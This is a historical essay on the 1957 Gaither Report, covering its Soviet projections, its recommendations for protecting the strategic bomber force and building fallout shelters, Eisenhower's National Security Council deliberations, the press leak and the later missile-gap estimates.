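The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, nearly three weeks after the visit to Omaha and 34 days before the panel reported. Most of the panel's work was done before the launch, and its conclusion that protecting SAC should come before building shelters did not depend on the satellite. The panel had taken up RAND's argument around May, and the study programme was fully organised and well under way by the time Gaither stepped down in September.

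The same is largely true of the missile threat. Moscow had announced a successful ICBM test in August, so the panel could have judged before October that the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development". Sputnik made that judgment much easier to believe because it was launched on a rocket of the same type.

Nitze, Lincoln and the steering committee had almost five weeks after Sputnik's launch to revise the text. They may well have made the wording more urgent, though how much they changed is uncertain. Sputnik's effect on the report's recipients is clearer. At the meeting on 7 November, Eisenhower said he had heard that day that fear had spread through the American population, and he still had to finish a television speech for that evening.

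## What the Gaither Report projected and recommended

The council heard the Gaither Report on the morning of 7 November 1957. Its main text was fourteen pages long, compared with 190 for the Killian report, and most of the detail was in seven appendices. The panel argued that Soviet military power was growing faster than American power and that SAC could lose its ability to strike back as early as 1959. It thought the country could afford the remedy, which would cost about $44 billion over five years. The panel never used the phrase "missile gap", although *The Master of the Game* (Burr and Wampler, 2004) describes the report as making the case for one.

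### Soviet output and Soviet arms

The panel began by estimating that Soviet gross national product was a little over a third of America's and growing one and a half times as fast. It worried more about how Moscow used that output. In 1957 the Soviet Union spent the equivalent of about $40 billion on its armed forces and another $17 billion on investment in heavy industry. The United States spent roughly the same total on the two, from an economy nearly three times as large.

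A chart in the Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957) compared American and Soviet production in 1956. American factories made 58 times as many cars as Soviet ones, and at least 25 times as many washing machines and refrigerators. But they made only twice as much steel and half as many machine tools, which factories need to make weapons and most other metal goods.

The panel wrote that in 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and did not produce jet engines. By 1957 it had enough fissionable material for at least 1,500 nuclear weapons. It had built 1,500 long-range bombers comparable to the B-29 and then replaced many of them with jets. It also had 3,000 short-range jet bombers, 250 to 300 new long-range submarines and an army of 175 divisions. It had been producing missiles with a range of 700 nautical miles for at least a year and had tested others at 950. The panel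 thought the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us" in ICBM development.

Much of this could not reach the United States. The short-range bombers and the missiles already in production threatened Europe and Asia. A large part of the rest was air defence, with 10,000 fighters, 4,000 radars and at least 60 missile sites of 60 launchers each. These would make it harder for SAC to get through, but they slightly weaken the panel's claim that the Soviet build-up went beyond any idea of defence.

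Although the panel trusted the rough size of these figures, a few pages later it complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and how they were changing. This gap was serious because the warning about 1959 depended on the pace of change. The panel urged the government to use every available means to get better intelligence, "even if some risks have to be taken". The members who knew about the U-2 flights were probably asking for more of them.

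### Checking the growth figures

The panel made two long-range projections from its economic figures but did not show its calculations. The illustrative calculations below use the 3.5 percent annual growth that the panel assumed for the United States in its budget appendix. Soviet growth, at 1.5 times that rate, is 5.25 percent.

The Gaither Report first projected that Soviet military spending might be double the American level in ten years if it kept growing as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed constant. If the two started out roughly equal, Soviet spending would have to grow about 7 percent a year. The Soviet economy was growing more slowly than that, so the military's share of it would have to rise by about a fifth over the decade, which was possible for a government that could hold down consumption. The assumption that American spending would stay constant was weaker. If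 it grew along with the American economy, Soviet spending would end the decade about 1.4 times as large.

The second projection does not work. The panel wrote that even if Soviet growth dropped to half its present rate by 1980, Soviet output would then be "more than half of ours". Suppose that it starts at 35 percent of American output in 1957. The results for 1980 are:

| Soviet growth, 1957–1980 | Soviet output in 1980 as a share of American |
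|---|---|
| Stays at 5.25 percent a year | About 51 percent |
| Falls steadily from 5.25 to about 2.6 percent a year | About 39 percent |

In the second case, Soviet growth averages about 3.9 percent, hardly more than the American rate. From about 1972, the Soviet economy would be growing more slowly than the American one. To reach half the size of the American economy by 1980, it would have had to start at about 45 percent.

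Somebody probably attached the result of the first calculation to the assumption of the second. The panel's sentence could still make sense if it meant that Soviet growth would stay high for two decades and then drop suddenly, but that is a strange way to read it. The slip changed none of the recommendations, but it made the long-term threat look larger, and a steering committee that included the president of the Brookings Institution did not correct it.

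### The four periods

Like the Killian panel, the Gaither panel divided the coming years into four periods. It based its timetable on "present programs" for the United States and "assumed" ones for the Soviet Union, so the timetable was a forecast of what would happen if Washington did nothing new.

| Period | Dates | Balance of strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | Late 1957 to 1959 or early 1960 | Each side can do the other great damage, and either might almost disarm the other by surprise. |
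| B | 1959 or early 1960 to 1961 or 1962 | The Soviet Union probably has a significant ICBM force and the United States probably does not. SAC has no missile warning and no hardened bases. |
| C | 1961 or 1962 to between 1970 and 1975 | Both have many more ICBMs. An attack by either could be decisive against a country without fallout shelters. |
| D | From between 1970 and 1975 | Missiles are more accurate, carry larger warheads and fire faster. An attack might kill nearly everyone in the cities. |

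The panel called an attack *decisive* if it essentially ended the victim's ability to strike back, reduced the victim's civil, political or cultural life to chaos, or did both. A country that can end its enemy's ability to strike back can win a war, but two countries that can only reduce each other to chaos have good reason not to fight. Because the panel used the same word for both results, its table can look more alarming than it is, especially for Period C.

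In Period A, Soviet bombers were as exposed on their airfields as SAC's were, and the panel thought that the Soviet Union, like the United States, would have too little left to retaliate with after a surprise attack. SAC was vulnerable only "at a time of lessened world tension", when its crews were not standing ready. Once SAC had an effective alert, the United States could attack decisively even after being surprised. The panel thought this might be the best time to negotiate, because the American position might never be so strong again.

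The panel noticed that the Soviet Union was producing few long-range jet bombers and apparently had no way to refuel its many medium bombers in the air. It concluded that the Soviet Union was taking a calculated risk by shifting its effort from bombers to long-range missiles. That was a reasonable guess, especially after the Soviet ICBM test in August and Sputnik in October. But the panel was treating a current weakness as evidence of a future threat, and it had no photographs of missile sites to support that conclusion. The shortage of bombers might also have meant that the Soviet Union was not trying very hard to develop the ability to attack the United States.

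In Period B an attack would come in two stages. ICBMs would destroy SAC's bases and weapons stores, and then bombers, carrying larger bombs than before, would attack a country that could no longer retaliate. American defences would probably stop only a small portion of the bombers if they flew low or jammed the radars. The panel called Period B "a very critical period" and wrote in the report's main text that SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable" by 1959. The Soviet Union did not have the missile force to do this by then.

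The Gaither Report projected "a significant ICBM delivery capability" but gave no number of missiles, so nobody could later say exactly how large a Soviet force would have proved it right. SAC had thirty or more bases in the United States, so an attack on them need not have taken a huge number. The number depended on how many missiles would work and how close they would land. The panel expected the early ones to miss by several miles, but a megaton warhead could still wreck parked bombers at some distance, which is why their lack of shelter mattered so much.

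The two panels disagreed most about the distant future. The Killian panel expected a stalemate by about 1965, in which neither side would have a sensible reason to strike. The Gaither panel expected an "extremely unstable equilibrium" after 1970. A working missile defence, for example, might temporarily make one country able to come close to annihilating the other, and there would be "no end to the technical moves and counter-moves".

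Directly under the timetable, the panel itself wrote that the table showed the "great importance of a continuing attempt" to reach a dependable agreement on limiting armaments. Elsewhere it suggested that a stronger alliance might bring Moscow to agree to arms control. The foreword to the 1976 edition by the Joint Committee on Defense Production wrongly claims that the report "entirely neglected" arms control, but the mistake is understandable. The panel gave arms limitation one sentence at the end of an appendix, with no proposal and no budget. The National Security Council did not assign that sentence to any agency when it divided up the report's conclusions.

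### Protecting and enlarging the striking force

The panel ranked its proposals by value for money and, following Wohlstetter's argument, rated those for the striking force highest. Its proposals for SAC dealt first with the existing threat from Soviet bombers, then with Soviet ICBMs, which it expected late in 1959.

To counter bombers, the Gaither Report recommended that SAC have perhaps 500 aircraft able to get away with their weapons aboard within the warning time. The alert SAC had begun on 1 October involved 129. The report also recommended better radar, because the warning network would not be complete until mid-1960 and some of its equipment would be obsolete by then. The network's extensions out to sea were also so short that Soviet bombers could fly around the ends "with distressing ease". Anti-aircraft missiles at the bases would provide some further protection.

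An ICBM takes only about half an hour to arrive, so the measures against it had to be more drastic:

- Radars in the far north, possibly at Thule in Greenland and Fairbanks in Alaska, would detect missiles in flight.
- SAC would cut its reaction time to between 7 and 22 minutes, depending on where each base was.
- The bombers would spread out over as many military airfields as practical, and possibly commercial ones.
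- A large part of the force would go into shelters able to withstand blast of 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. Most houses collapse at about 5.
- Existing anti-aircraft missiles, with better radars, would try to shoot down incoming warheads over the bases.

Little of this was new. The table of contents of R-290, the RAND study that had brought SAC into the panel's assignment, already listed warning of an ICBM attack, a faster response and alert shelters for aircraft. The panel's contribution was to rank these measures above everything else the government might buy. The measures also partly backed each other up, since shelters and dispersal would save some bombers even if the warning failed, though warning was useless unless crews could react to it.

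The panel thought a crash programme could provide some warning of missiles by early 1959, whereas existing programmes would not provide reliable warning until 1961 or 1962. If the panel was right, a fairly small effort could have prevented much of the gap in warning.

It also wanted many more missiles:

| Weapon | Existing plan | Panel's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Thor and Jupiter IRBMs | 60 | 240 |
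| Atlas and Titan ICBMs | 80 | 600 |
| Polaris submarines | 6 by 1965, with the first ready in 1963 | About 18 by 1965, with the first ready by 1962 |

The Gaither Report called for more Thor, Jupiter, Atlas and Titan missiles "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability". This reason does not quite follow from the report's own argument that deterrence depends on how many weapons survive an attack. An unprotected missile gives an enemy another target but adds little to deterrence. The panel partly met this objection by asking for hardened bases for all but the first Atlas missiles. Even so, the 840 land-based missiles it recommended came close to the thousand that Eisenhower had told the council in 1955 he saw no purpose in having.

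The full ICBM force would also have arrived too late. The panel expected the first site in 1959 but all 600 missiles only by the end of fiscal year 1963, after the critical period was supposed to be over. The IRBMs would come sooner, with one squadron overseas in the last quarter of 1958 and sixteen before the end of 1960. But they burned liquid fuel and would stand on allied territory, and the panel thought a land version of the solid-fuelled Polaris would be much better for that purpose. During the critical period, SAC would still have depended mostly on its bombers, and therefore on warning and the alert.

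The last of the highest-priority proposals was to strengthen American and allied forces for small wars. The panel also asked for a study of when and how nuclear weapons could be useful in such wars, to be done at the national level rather than left to the separate military services.

### Air defence and fallout shelters

The panel gave civilian protection a "somewhat lower than highest value", but argued that it would both save lives and make the American promise to defend Europe more credible. If American cities were unprotected, it reasoned, both Moscow and the allies might doubt that a president would use SAC unless the United States itself was attacked directly.

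The Gaither Report projected that existing air defences would do very little against a Soviet attack. The panel thought they might give considerable protection against bombers that came in at moderately high altitude without jamming the radars, but a careful enemy was unlikely to attack that way. It wanted a large programme to fix the two weaknesses, jamming and low-level attack, before the government spent more on the system as a whole. It hoped for a highly effective air defence by 1963.

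Missiles were harder to stop. A modified anti-aircraft missile might protect an airfield, but it would intercept the warhead at 30,000 feet or lower, where the explosion could hurt people on the ground. A defence for cities had to intercept warheads much higher up and tell them from decoys, and nobody yet knew how to do that. The panel still wanted the basic parts installed early so that they could be improved later. It knew of no adequate defence against missiles fired from submarines.

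The panel rejected evacuating or dispersing the population as too costly and difficult. It compared four shelter programmes, ranging from fallout shelters alone to combinations with blast shelters, under several patterns of attack. In its middle case, 2,500 megatons landed on a mixture of military and civilian targets, and about half the population would be casualties without protection. Fallout shelters for everyone would cost about $25 billion and prevent nearly half of those casualties. If the attack fell entirely on military targets, the shelters would do at least as well, saving perhaps fifty million lives.

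The panel expected a population of 200 million by 1966, so its middle case meant about 100 million casualties without shelters and more than 50 million with fallout shelters. Adding blast shelters, for another $20 to $30 billion, might reduce the total to about 20 million. As a rough illustration, each casualty prevented would cost a little over $500 with fallout shelters, and each further one prevented by blast shelters would cost $600 to $1,000. That difference is not enormous, and the panel had better reasons for waiting on blast shelters. Engineers did not know enough about designing them, and people had to be inside before the bomb went off, which missiles would make much harder. Survivors of the blast would have one to five hours to reach a fallout shelter.

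The panel preferred fallout shelters combined with air defence, and acknowledged that this assumed the air defence's two weaknesses "can and will be eliminated". If they were not, the country might have to turn to blast shelters. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, calls the panel's work the epitome of worst-case planning. That description fits the panel's treatment of Soviet missiles better than its treatment of American radar, where it expected engineers to solve long-standing problems within a few years.

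The Gaither Report was also optimistic about life after an attack. The $25 billion included supplies for two or three weeks in the shelters, and the panel expected that survivors could then "pull through and remake a way of life". Yet it also admitted that "far too little is really known" about how industry would recover, or even what survivors would need as a minimum. The claim about recovery therefore had much less support than the casualty figures, which were based on specified attacks. The panel recommended stockpiles to last six to twelve months, hardened factories for drugs and liquid fuels, and medical research, which it thought required more planning than money.

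The panel believed that shelters would help to deter an attack, partly by making the country a less tempting target and partly by convincing Moscow that the United States was ready to use SAC. Critics mentioned in the 1976 foreword concluded the opposite, because a country that digs shelters may seem to be preparing for a nuclear exchange. The effect depends largely on whether the other side already fears an attack. The panel, which started from the view that Soviet intentions were expansionist, did not consider this. It did worry that friendly countries might see a shelter programme as a retreat to "Fortress America", so it wanted the programme tied to closer cooperation with allies, including nuclear weapons for NATO that would stay in American custody until war came.

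Eisenhower approved the concept of fallout shelters in January 1958 but put off carrying it out, according to the State Department's *Briefing note for the 372d NSC meeting* (1958).

### The bill

The first rank of measures would cost about $19 billion over the fiscal years 1959 to 1963 and the second about $25 billion, on top of an annual defence budget of $38 billion. The panel spread the money as follows, in billions of dollars:

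| Fiscal year | Striking force | Civilian protection | Total | Federal surplus or deficit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 2.87 | 1.86 | 4.73 | −1.73 |
| 1960 | 4.56 | 4.38 | 8.94 | −4.24 |
| 1961 | 5.04 | 6.88 | 11.92 | −5.32 |
| 1962 | 3.65 | 6.01 | 9.66 | −1.16 |
| 1963 | 2.97 | 6.00 | 8.97 | +1.53 |
| Total | 19.09 | 25.13 | 44.22 | −10.92 |

The second-rank total of $25.13 billion is hard to reconcile with the shelter estimate. Fallout shelters alone were expected to cost about $25 billion, and the panel suggested building them over perhaps five years, but the total also had to cover better air defence and work on protecting cities from missiles. The figures are consistent only if private owners paid for some of the shelters or if some of the spending came after 1963. The panel expected private investment in the shelters and further spending after 1963, but it did not estimate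 either amount.

The country could certainly produce enough for the full programme. In the peak year of 1961, defence would take about $50 billion, or roughly 10 percent of the national product the panel projected, compared with 14 percent during the Korean War. But the programme would require higher taxes, more debt and cuts elsewhere. Shelters would also use so much steel, cement and labour that work on highways would probably have to start more slowly.

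The first-rank measures were much easier to pay for. The panel calculated that existing taxes would cover them, though with only $130 million to spare in 1959. This estimate depended on uninterrupted economic growth, no inflation, and the rest of the defence budget staying at $38 billion for five years. At a later National Security Council meeting, Fred Scribner of the Treasury agreed that the government could take on the "highest value" measures without new taxes. He added that the forecast of receipts depended on the economy returning to its early 1957 level by early 1959, and that otherwise receipts would fall.

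## Eisenhower's response to the Gaither Report and the leak to the press

The panel's leaders briefed Eisenhower on 4 November 1957, three days before they briefed the full council. Gaither told him that American air defences were almost insignificant, that an enemy could knock out SAC on the ground "today", and that up to half the population might be casualties in a war. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) for that day records the president's reply at length.

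Eisenhower thought American forces were stronger than the panel suggested. Overseas bases let SAC spread out and surrounded the Soviet Union. Once both sides had missiles, the West could therefore threaten it from many directions. He expected aircraft to remain the main weapon for five more years, during which the United States could strike the heavier blow. That put the critical period at about 1962, not 1959. Some scientists had told him a few days earlier that the country was not behind but would have to work hard to stay level.

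His point about the bases was weaker than it sounds. RAND had called dependence on them SAC's greatest weakness, and the Soviet Union was already producing missiles that could reach many of them.

He also knew about the U-2 photographs, which he could not discuss with most of the panel. The photographs had undercut claims of a bomber gap the year before and probably explain some of his calm about Soviet strength, although he does not mention them in the records of either November meeting. But they could not show how quickly American bombers would take off in an attack. He largely agreed with the panel on that subject. He wanted SAC dispersed, complained that dispersal was slow, and thought money for defence should go first to protecting the striking force.

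His deeper disagreement with the panel was over how long the effort would last. The panel had costed a five-year programme, but Eisenhower thought the country would have to bear the burden until the Soviet system changed from within. He said Americans would accept a heavy burden for a couple of years, but it was very hard to get them to accept one indefinitely. A free economy also depended on incentives, which the panel had not studied. Someone had recently advised him to call for a short burst of effort and not to mention forty years, but he thought that would mislead people.

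Eisenhower gave shelters a low priority. John McCloy, the banker on the advisory panel, said they would cost about $100 for each life they might save. The panel's own figures imply roughly $500, so McCloy or the note-taker had probably confused the cost of saving a life with the cost of sheltering one person. Eisenhower accepted that shelters might help deter an attack, but he did not see how the country could survive as an organised society if half its cities and industry were gone.

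### The council meeting of 7 November

Robert Cutler, the president's assistant for national security, told the council it would not have to decide anything that day. Robert Sprague summarised the report, Jerome Wiesner spoke on air defence, William Webster on shelters, Robert Calkins of Brookings on costs, and William Foster on the organisation of the Pentagon. Robert Lovett added that the picture was grim but there was "light at the end of the tunnel".

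Eisenhower said he was extremely sorry that the presentations left little time for discussion. According to the minutes of the National Security Council, he liked the proposal to merge the civil defence agency with the Office of Defense Mobilization. He then asked whether the panel wanted government controls on the economy. His administration had abolished such controls on taking office because it believed the economy would grow faster without them. He said that if the country needed them, it should impose them promptly. McCloy doubted that improving SAC and the air defences would require any. He was less sure about shelters and wanted to think further before supporting them.

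Eisenhower asked John Foster Dulles how the allies would react to an American shelter programme when they had none of their own. Dulles answered that the United States could "write off" its European allies if it protected its own people from radiation and left the British and French exposed. He also objected to treating the struggle as mainly military. The Soviet Union, he said, had made its largest gains between 1945 and 1950, when it had almost no nuclear weapons, and few gains since it had acquired them. He argued that if shelters and arms used up the money for economic competition, the country could lose the cold war while preparing for a military conflict that might never come.

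This was a good argument against the $25 billion for civilian protection, but it hardly applied to the panel's first priority. Dulles himself said that the United States must preserve its power to retaliate "at all costs".

Eisenhower remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people. His own government could not do that, and had to persuade the public that the problem was difficult but that the country could overcome it.

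A smaller group then went to Eisenhower's office to hear the secret figures on how few SAC bombers could have taken off in time. Sprague added that stronger Soviet defences would make it harder for the surviving bombers to reach their targets. He said that bombs aboard aircraft shot down over the Soviet Union would still explode and spread fallout there. Dulles asked one question, Eisenhower thanked the visitors, and the meeting ended.

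The report did not immediately change the budget. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) for 11 November shows Neil McElroy, the new Secretary of Defense, presenting a budget the Pentagon had based on the old $38 billion guideline. But Eisenhower had already told the panel's leaders that an increase above that figure was inevitable. Inflation alone had raised prices by 6 percent since he accepted the guideline.

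### Killian's new post and the agencies' replies

By then Eisenhower had a science adviser in the White House, Killian. The Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977) dates his appointment to 3 November. The Science Advisory Committee moved to the White House on 21 November and became the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee nominated its own chairman, and Killian served as both chairman and science adviser until George Kistiakowsky succeeded him in July 1959.

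Killian's job was to tell the president how the government's scientific programmes were going, recommend changes, and anticipate technical developments. Eisenhower had needed a special panel for this in 1954, but he now had a permanent adviser with a small staff, who could attend council meetings and question a department's answer. The appointment came before the Gaither Report, so the report did not cause it. The Library attributes the new office mainly to the public's loss of confidence in American technology and to the services' rivalry over missiles.

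The agencies sent in their comments on the Gaither Report by the middle of December, and the council took them up on 6 January 1958. Killian spoke first after Cutler's long briefing. He was not an entirely detached judge, having sat on the subcommittee that oversaw the study. But according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958), he raised questions and did not defend the panel's conclusions:

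- Was the panel right that a surprise missile attack could cripple SAC in 1959–1960, given its estimate of the threat and the defences already planned?
- If so, what more should the government do to make sure that enough of the force survived, and should that include blast shelters?
- Would bombers be so vulnerable by the early 1960s that the country should commit itself to producing missiles now, despite the technical risks?

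The order was sensible because the missile programme and the protection of SAC both depended on the answer to the first question, and that answer depended on an intelligence estimate.

Donald Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said the Pentagon's proposals would cost perhaps half as much as the panel's but covered what it considered the most essential areas. The Navy was working on a plan for nine Polaris submarines instead of three, though the money was not yet available. Quarles admitted that the current radar programme fell far short of an ideal warning network, but said a perfect one would cost far more than the department had ever thought wise to spend on continental defence.

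Eisenhower said that the alert and American retaliatory power interested him most in the report. He asked General Nathan Twining, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how long it would take to get 15 aircraft off the ground at each of SAC's 31 bases if each base had one squadron of B-52s. Twining said about 20 minutes under ideal conditions. This would have put 465 bombers in the air, close to the 500 the panel wanted, but 20 minutes was near the slow end of the panel's target of 7 to 22 minutes. Eisenhower concluded that if the Air Force expected to rely on bombers for a long time, money for early warning and dispersal would be well spent.

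Eisenhower was warier about missiles. He accepted that the Pentagon had to start producing some before testing was complete, but once it had the number it absolutely needed, he wanted production to level off until further tests had perfected the design. Ten days later Allen Dulles reported that the Soviet Union had not tested an ICBM since early September, which may have reinforced Eisenhower's caution. Dulles also raised the possibility that the tests were continuing undetected. Eisenhower, who said he was "shooting from the hip", guessed that Soviet engineers were having trouble, because in his experience testing became more frequent as a weapon matured.

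### The shelter debate of 16 January

The council devoted most of its next meeting to shelters. Leo Hoegh, the head of the civil defence agency, asked it to begin a national programme costing $22.5 billion, with $750 million in the first year. He said shelters might save 50 million people and would cost about $125 a head, the price of a year's car insurance. He also repeated the panel's argument that shelters would strengthen deterrence. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) show that almost nobody at the meeting agreed to the full programme.

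John Foster Dulles disputed the claim that shelters would deter Moscow. He doubted that a people could sustain an offensive and a defensive mood at once, and thought that "burrowing into the ground" would make Americans less bold. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that if finished shelters would deter Moscow, a large building programme might tempt it to attack before they were ready. He also said that most of these arguments were imponderable and that people could cite them for either side.

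Several speakers complained that fallout shelters would protect the countryside but not the cities. McElroy thought city taxpayers would refuse to pay for them unless the administration gave them "a terrific scare". Voters in his home town had just rejected a bond issue for a modest civil defence scheme. Killian pointed out that the objection was partly mistaken, because a fallout shelter in a city would protect people if the bombs fell elsewhere, such as on SAC bases. Twining repeated the objection anyway, and Eisenhower said it had impressed him.

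Eisenhower doubted the value of shelters mainly because so many people would die even with them. Shelters might reduce the deaths by a third, but he saw no way of living in a country that had suffered the other two-thirds. Vice President Richard Nixon argued that if 40 million people died with shelters and 60 million without, the United States would be finished in either case, so the money should go to measures that might stop an attack. Harold Stassen, the disarmament adviser, gave the best reply, which was that war might come in spite of deterrence, and survivors would then need protection from radiation in order to rebuild. Eisenhower partly accepted this, saying that shelters might add to the country's chances if air defences could bring the damage down to "manageable proportions".

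The Budget Bureau's charts showed that the government could pay for the highest-priority measures over five years and still have a surplus. Adding shelters would produce a deficit of $19 billion, well above the panel's estimate of about $11 billion. Eisenhower thought even the charts were optimistic, because they held the Pentagon's other costs steady. In his experience, a new weapon always cost more in its third, fourth and fifth years than anyone had estimated. But Raymond Saulnier, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, said the economy could bear the programme if the country needed it. The National Security Council recorded that cost had been one element in its decision "but not the determining" one. That seems accurate for shelters, since most of the speakers who opposed them would have done so even at half the price.

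The council decided not to start a national shelter programme "now". It accepted fallout shelter as a concept in civil defence policy, and asked a committee to report by mid-March on research, shelters in new federal buildings, and advice to householders. Accepting the concept created few obligations. George Allen, the head of the US Information Agency, had wanted to go further by publishing the shelter proposal and flatly rejecting it.

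### What the government adopted

For the military measures, the council ordered twelve follow-up reports, most of them due between the end of January and August 1958. The position late that January was as follows:

| Subject | The panel's proposal | Position in January 1958 | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alert | About 500 bombers able to leave in time | Alert running since October 1957; report on faster reaction due in April | Accepted in principle; already begun |
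| SAC dispersal | As many military airfields as practical, perhaps commercial ones | Existing programme continuing; report on going faster and using other airfields due in April | Partly accepted |
| Missile warning radar | Crash programme to give some warning by early 1959 | First stations due in December 1960; report on advancing the dates due in April | Partly accepted, without the crash programme |
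| IRBMs | 240 instead of 60 | 120 planned by the end of 1960 | Partly accepted |
| ICBMs | 600 instead of 80 by mid-1963 | 130 planned | Largely refused for the time being |
| Polaris | About 18 submarines instead of 6 | 3 in the Pentagon's current plans; Navy working on 9 | Undecided |
| Pentagon reorganisation | More unified management | Eisenhower preparing his own changes | Accepted in general; already begun |
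| Fallout shelters | National programme of about $25 billion | Concept approved, programme refused | Refused in substance |

The panel was probably not responsible for all of the "accepted" entries. SAC's alert and its dispersal programme were older than the report. The planned number of IRBMs doubled and that of ICBMs rose by more than half, but these increases came in the months after Sputnik, when the Pentagon also faced pressure from Congress. Quarles expected legislators to support perhaps 100 missile submarines, far more than the panel had asked for. At the 16 January meeting, Cutler and Killian both told a Treasury official that the Pentagon's budget for 1959 did not include the panel's measures. Quarles's "half" must therefore have consisted largely of proposals, or of increases that the Pentagon could justify without the panel.

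Eisenhower was ahead of his advisers on reorganising the Pentagon. On 4 November he told the panel's leaders that he was coming to think the services should handle only training, supply and administration, under a fully unified joint staff. McElroy was already planning to put future missile development under one director. By 21 January Eisenhower was saying that he would assign the use of future missiles to field commanders rather than to any single service, according to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. In 1958 the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency and a director of defence research and engineering. The panel was a respected source of support for a change Eisenhower already wanted, and he told its leaders that their influence encouraged him.

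According to the publisher's summary of Snead's *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War*, the panel's recommendations led to higher defence spending and a larger nuclear arsenal. This is probably partly true, but the January record shows many other causes. Snead argues more convincingly that Eisenhower judged the report by a consistent set of values and through his usual procedures. Eisenhower had wanted a protected striking force, limited numbers of missiles and a sound economy since at least 1955, and he accepted the parts of the report that fitted these aims.

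The panel most clearly changed the council's agenda. In 1955 the council had only noted the danger to SAC's bases. Now the Pentagon had to report by April on whether to shorten reaction time and speed up dispersal, with figures for each year to 1961, though this did not guarantee quick action.

### The leak

At the end of the meeting on 7 November, Eisenhower said it would be interesting to test how long the council could keep the morning's business secret. It stayed secret for about six weeks, and the report's existence for less time. Dozens of people had heard the briefing, and more had worked on the study. Time's *Civil Defense* described news of a "mysterious report" streaming through Washington. This was probably in November, since the magazine dated the panel's creation to six months earlier.

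Chalmers Roberts published his account in the Washington Post on 20 December. Nixon later told the council that it contained most of the panel's recommendations. The New York Herald Tribune published its own summary two days after Roberts's article. Congressional Quarterly reprinted the article within a week, and it later appeared in the Congressional Record, so members of Congress could quote the substance of a document they were not allowed to see.

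It is uncertain who talked to Roberts. The National Guardian (1958), a left-wing weekly, relayed reports that several panel members had urged Eisenhower to publish the Gaither Report "to alert the people", and that he had overruled them. This would have given them a motive to leak it, but it is not evidence that any of them did, and the paper noted that Gaither and his colleagues were keeping quiet.

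The leak came while a Senate subcommittee on military preparedness, under the Democratic leader Lyndon Johnson, was investigating the missile programme, and senators wanted the text. On 23 December White House officials agreed to find out how much of the report's factual material the subcommittee already had. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, Allen Dulles (1957) replied the next day that in November he had given the subcommittee nearly all the significant facts about Soviet forces, often in more detail than the report did. The exceptions he listed included the number of Soviet radars and some long-range predictions about Soviet missile defence. The larger difference was that he had described only Soviet forces, while the panel had compared the Soviet Union with the United States and set out the results in a timetable.

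James Hagerty, the president's press secretary, took advantage of this on 28 December. The New Zealand Press Association's *Strength of U.S* reported him as saying that, as far as he knew, the report contained no factual information that had been unavailable to congressional committees. Dulles's memo mostly supports him, if "factual" excludes the comparisons that made the report alarming. Hagerty also denied that the panel had found the United States weak "at this time", saying "the report says just the opposite". This was misleading. The panel did expect the worst danger to come later, but Gaither had told Eisenhower in person that the deterrent was already inadequate.

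At the council meeting of 6 January, Eisenhower's advisers argued about what to do next. Gordon Gray, the head of the Office of Defense Mobilization, favoured releasing a summary, because what people were saying about the report was much worse than the report itself. Nixon agreed, but wanted to publish the recommendations without the timetable because he feared how it would affect the allies. Robert Anderson, the Treasury Secretary, suggested briefing selected members of Congress orally, and John Foster Dulles just wanted to know what to tell members who asked him about the report. Cutler opposed any written version, "violently" according to the minutes.

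Both sides had reasonable arguments. Reports to the president were normally privileged, and advisers might write more cautiously if they expected newspapers to publish their words. But secrecy left the public with only the press accounts and a denial. A summary might have shown that the panel thought the danger could be overcome and the country could afford the most urgent measures. It could not have been very reassuring, though, unless it omitted the warning about 1959.

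Eisenhower said on 6 January that he had not ruled out releasing a summary, but he never released the full report. In public he maintained that its conclusions were no more important than those of other study groups (Gwertzman, 1973, *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.*). The leaked version helped to spread the belief in a missile gap, which John F. Kennedy used against Nixon in the 1960 presidential election. Nixon, who had wanted to publish the recommendations, could not use the report itself to answer the accusation. As president, Kennedy also refused to release it.

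The New York Times requested the Gaither Report in 1972 under new classification rules. The National Security Council refused that October, and the Times appealed to a government review committee. In January 1973 the committee declassified the report, the first time it had overruled an agency. The committee's chairman was John Eisenhower, the former president's son.

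## The missile gap: how the Gaither projections compared with the facts

The Gaither panel expected the Soviet Union to have a "significant" ICBM force by 1959. Kennedy campaigned partly on the missile gap. In September 1961, eight months after he took office, the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers that could fire ICBMs at the United States. They did not expect many more in the next few months.

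### The official estimates, 1957–1961

Since the panel gave no number of missiles, the official estimates of the time are the best guide to what it had in mind. The agencies were revising them as the panel finished its work. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, dated 10 December 1957, defined a first operational capability as ten prototype missiles with trained crews at completed launching sites. The agencies had previously expected this in 1960 or 1961, but according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, they now expected it between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years.

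The dates weaken the defense that the panel simply used the official figures. When it reported on 7 November, the latest full estimate of Soviet missiles was eight months old and seems to have put the first ten in 1960 or 1961. The panel therefore chose 1959 a month before the agencies did. Some of its members had special access to intelligence and may well have known that the revision was coming.

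In August 1958 the agencies moved their projected date for the first ten Soviet ICBMs to 1959, for 100 to 1960 and for 500 to 1961 or 1962. They had picked the figures 100 and 500 arbitrarily, according to a footnote in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. The projections were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce and deploy, not of what Moscow wanted or would have. The agencies also admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. In November they postponed the dates for 100 and 500 missiles by about another year.

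People outside the agencies could easily miss this distinction. In February 1959, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union might have three times as many operational ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. He expected the gap to be temporary, but the headlines focused on the ratio.

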